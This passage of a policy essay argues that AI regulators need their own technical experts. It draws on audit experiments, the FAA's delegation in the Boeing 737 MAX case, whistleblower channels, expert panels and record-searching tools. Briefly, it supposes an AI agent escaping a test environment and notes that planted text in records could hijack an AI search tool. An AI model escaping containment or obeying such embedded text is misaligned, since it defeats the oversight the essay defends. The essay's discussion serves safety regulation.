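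Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules, so they already knew how to measure pollution. A rule requiring auditors to have technical expertise, such as the one in Illinois, would therefore not have fixed the old system.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also involved checking physical measurements, which an engineer can repeat with the right equipment. To back-check an AI audit, the regulator would have to rerun an evaluation or go through the original logs, which takes much rarer skills. Suppose an auditor softens 3 of the 30 findings in a report, and the regulator rechecks 6 of the 30 at random. The regulator has a 50% chance of picking at least one softened finding, but its examiner still has to recognise that the finding was softened.

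Assigning auditors at random is harder when there are few of them. If only four organisations can assess biological risks and two have worked for the developer, the regulator has only two to choose from. Central payment is easier to copy. A state could collect the audit fee from the developer, then choose and pay the auditor itself.

A regulator could also use experts who take no money from developers. The Federation of American Scientists recommends government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they have no business from developers to lose, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would add time and cost.

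### How the FAA lost track of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's employees did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to act on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 such employees, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a staff of about 45. According to the Transportation Department's Inspector General, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated nearly nine-tenths.

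MCAS became more powerful during that time. In Boeing's original design, it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and made the software work at low speeds too. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed told the Inspector General that they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

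Some people at Boeing knew about the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. US House investigators found that at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test and that none of them told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group in charge of training.

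Delegation can work. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer, and it could hardly have checked every part of every aircraft itself. But its own engineers needed to know the design well enough to notice when a minor system had become a critical one. Although the FAA had many engineers, those who needed to know about MCAS didn't have the facts, and they had left the people who knew the facts to supervise themselves.

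Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves each employee whom a manufacturer selects to act for it, and managers who pressure these employees can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions behind it, including how quickly pilots will react. The law also authorised money for more specialists. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to punish employees who act for the FAA.

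An AI regulator that relied on auditors could miss a change in the same way. An auditor might approve a model that can only answer questions, and a month later the developer might let it run programs and send e-mails. The developer could accurately call this a product update, and a regulator without engineers might not realise that the audit no longer applied.

### Whistleblowers

A developer's employee can tell a regulator about things that aren't in the documents it has received, such as a training run left out of the compute total or a manager's instruction not to record an incident. The employee may also know why it happened, which can help the regulator distinguish a mistake from a lie.

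Legal protection for employees who report concerns varies. In Illinois, large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They must update the employee who made the report every month and give directors and officers a summary of the reports every quarter. Employees covered by the law can also call a hotline at the Attorney General's office. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for preparing governments for advanced AI, recommends secure channels through which employees can tell the government what they know.

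The quarterly summaries could help an examiner in Illinois even if nobody calls the hotline. If a March summary describes an agent escaping from a test environment and the company says it discovered the incident in June, the examiner could ask the company to explain the discrepancy. The state would first have to obtain the summaries, and somebody would have to recognise that two different descriptions refer to the same event.

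Regulators also need experts to read tips, because honest employees can be wrong. An engineer who sees a large job missing from the compute total may not know that it was an abandoned experiment, which the rules let the company leave out. Suppose a regulator receives 50 tips, of which 10 describe real violations, and has time to investigate 20. If it chooses at random, it will find 4 of the violations on average, or 8 if a specialist first rules out 25 of the mistaken tips. Without a specialist, a regulator can mishandle even a detailed tip, as the SEC did with the complaints about Madoff.

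### Expert panels

A panel of academics is most useful for scientific questions that arise in several cases, such as whether a chemistry test measures anything that would help an attacker. The EU's panel of 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, so the office doesn't have to spot every danger itself.

Panel members usually have other jobs and rely on the evidence they are given. If the regulator asks whether an evaluation was well designed, they may answer correctly without learning that the developer left out half the runs. A technical employee at the regulator has to find the weak point in the report, turn it into a precise question and collect the records the panel needs. She also has to understand the answer when the experts disagree. Some panel members may have research funding from a developer, and a lawyer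 can check for that more easily than she can tell whether it has affected their judgement.

### AI tools that search company records

Software can search far more records than a team of examiners could read. It could compare every version of an incident report, or search a developer's internal messages for signs that staff knew about a problem earlier than the company said. But even with a good tool, examiners can still have a great deal of work to do.

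Suppose a developer hands over a million messages, of which 50 matter, and a tool flags 90% of those 50 and 1% of the rest. It would flag 45 messages that matter and about 10,000 that don't. An examiner who reads 400 messages a day would need about five weeks to go through them, and only about one in 220 would be useful. She has to know enough about the developer's work to recognise the useful ones, because an engineer writing about a serious failure may refer to it only by a job number and an abbreviation.

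The tool has also missed five important messages, and checking a random sample of those it didn't flag is unlikely to reveal them. If she reads 1,000, she has about a 0.5% chance of seeing one of the five. A better method is to plant invented messages in a copy of the records before the search. If the tool finds 45 out of 50, its true success rate for messages of that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. Somebody who knows how engineers write has to invent the messages, or the tool may find them much more easily than the real ones.

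The examiner also has to check the AI tool's conclusions against the original records, because the tool can make mistakes like those of the AI agents METR used after the Hugging Face break-in. Company records can contain text that the tool mistakes for an instruction, so the regulator needs a security specialist to test the tool before the regulator relies on it in a case.

### What the regulator has to do itself

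Even under Ball's plan, the government approves the private auditors. He also thinks government experts should work directly with developers on some threats, such as foreign attempts to hack them, because the government has most of the relevant knowledge. California gives a state agency the job of recognising and suspending expert auditors. If that agency has no technical staff, it will have to choose auditors mainly by their qualifications and reputation, though the auditors who reported false readings in Gujarat were qualified.

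The regulator also has to control the back-checks. It could pay outside engineers to do them, as the researchers in Gujarat did, but neither the developer nor the auditor should decide which findings to recheck. Someone at the regulator has to be able to tell which findings matter most and whether a different result indicates a false report or ordinary variation between tests.

Congress reached a similar conclusion about the assumptions behind critical aircraft systems. A comparable assumption in AI might be a developer's claim that a monitor will catch a dangerous agent in time. An auditor can test the monitor, but the regulator's own engineers should understand how quickly it has to work, what happens if it fails, and which later changes to the model would make the test outdated.

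The Federation of American Scientists would also leave the final decision to the government. An auditor might report that a model failed a dangerous task in 195 of 200 attempts, and that a new safeguard blocked the five successes. Before allowing the release, the official in charge has to decide whether five successes are too many and whether the safeguard will work outside the test. If she can't follow the evidence, she will probably have to accept the auditor's opinion, which in effect lets the auditor decide.
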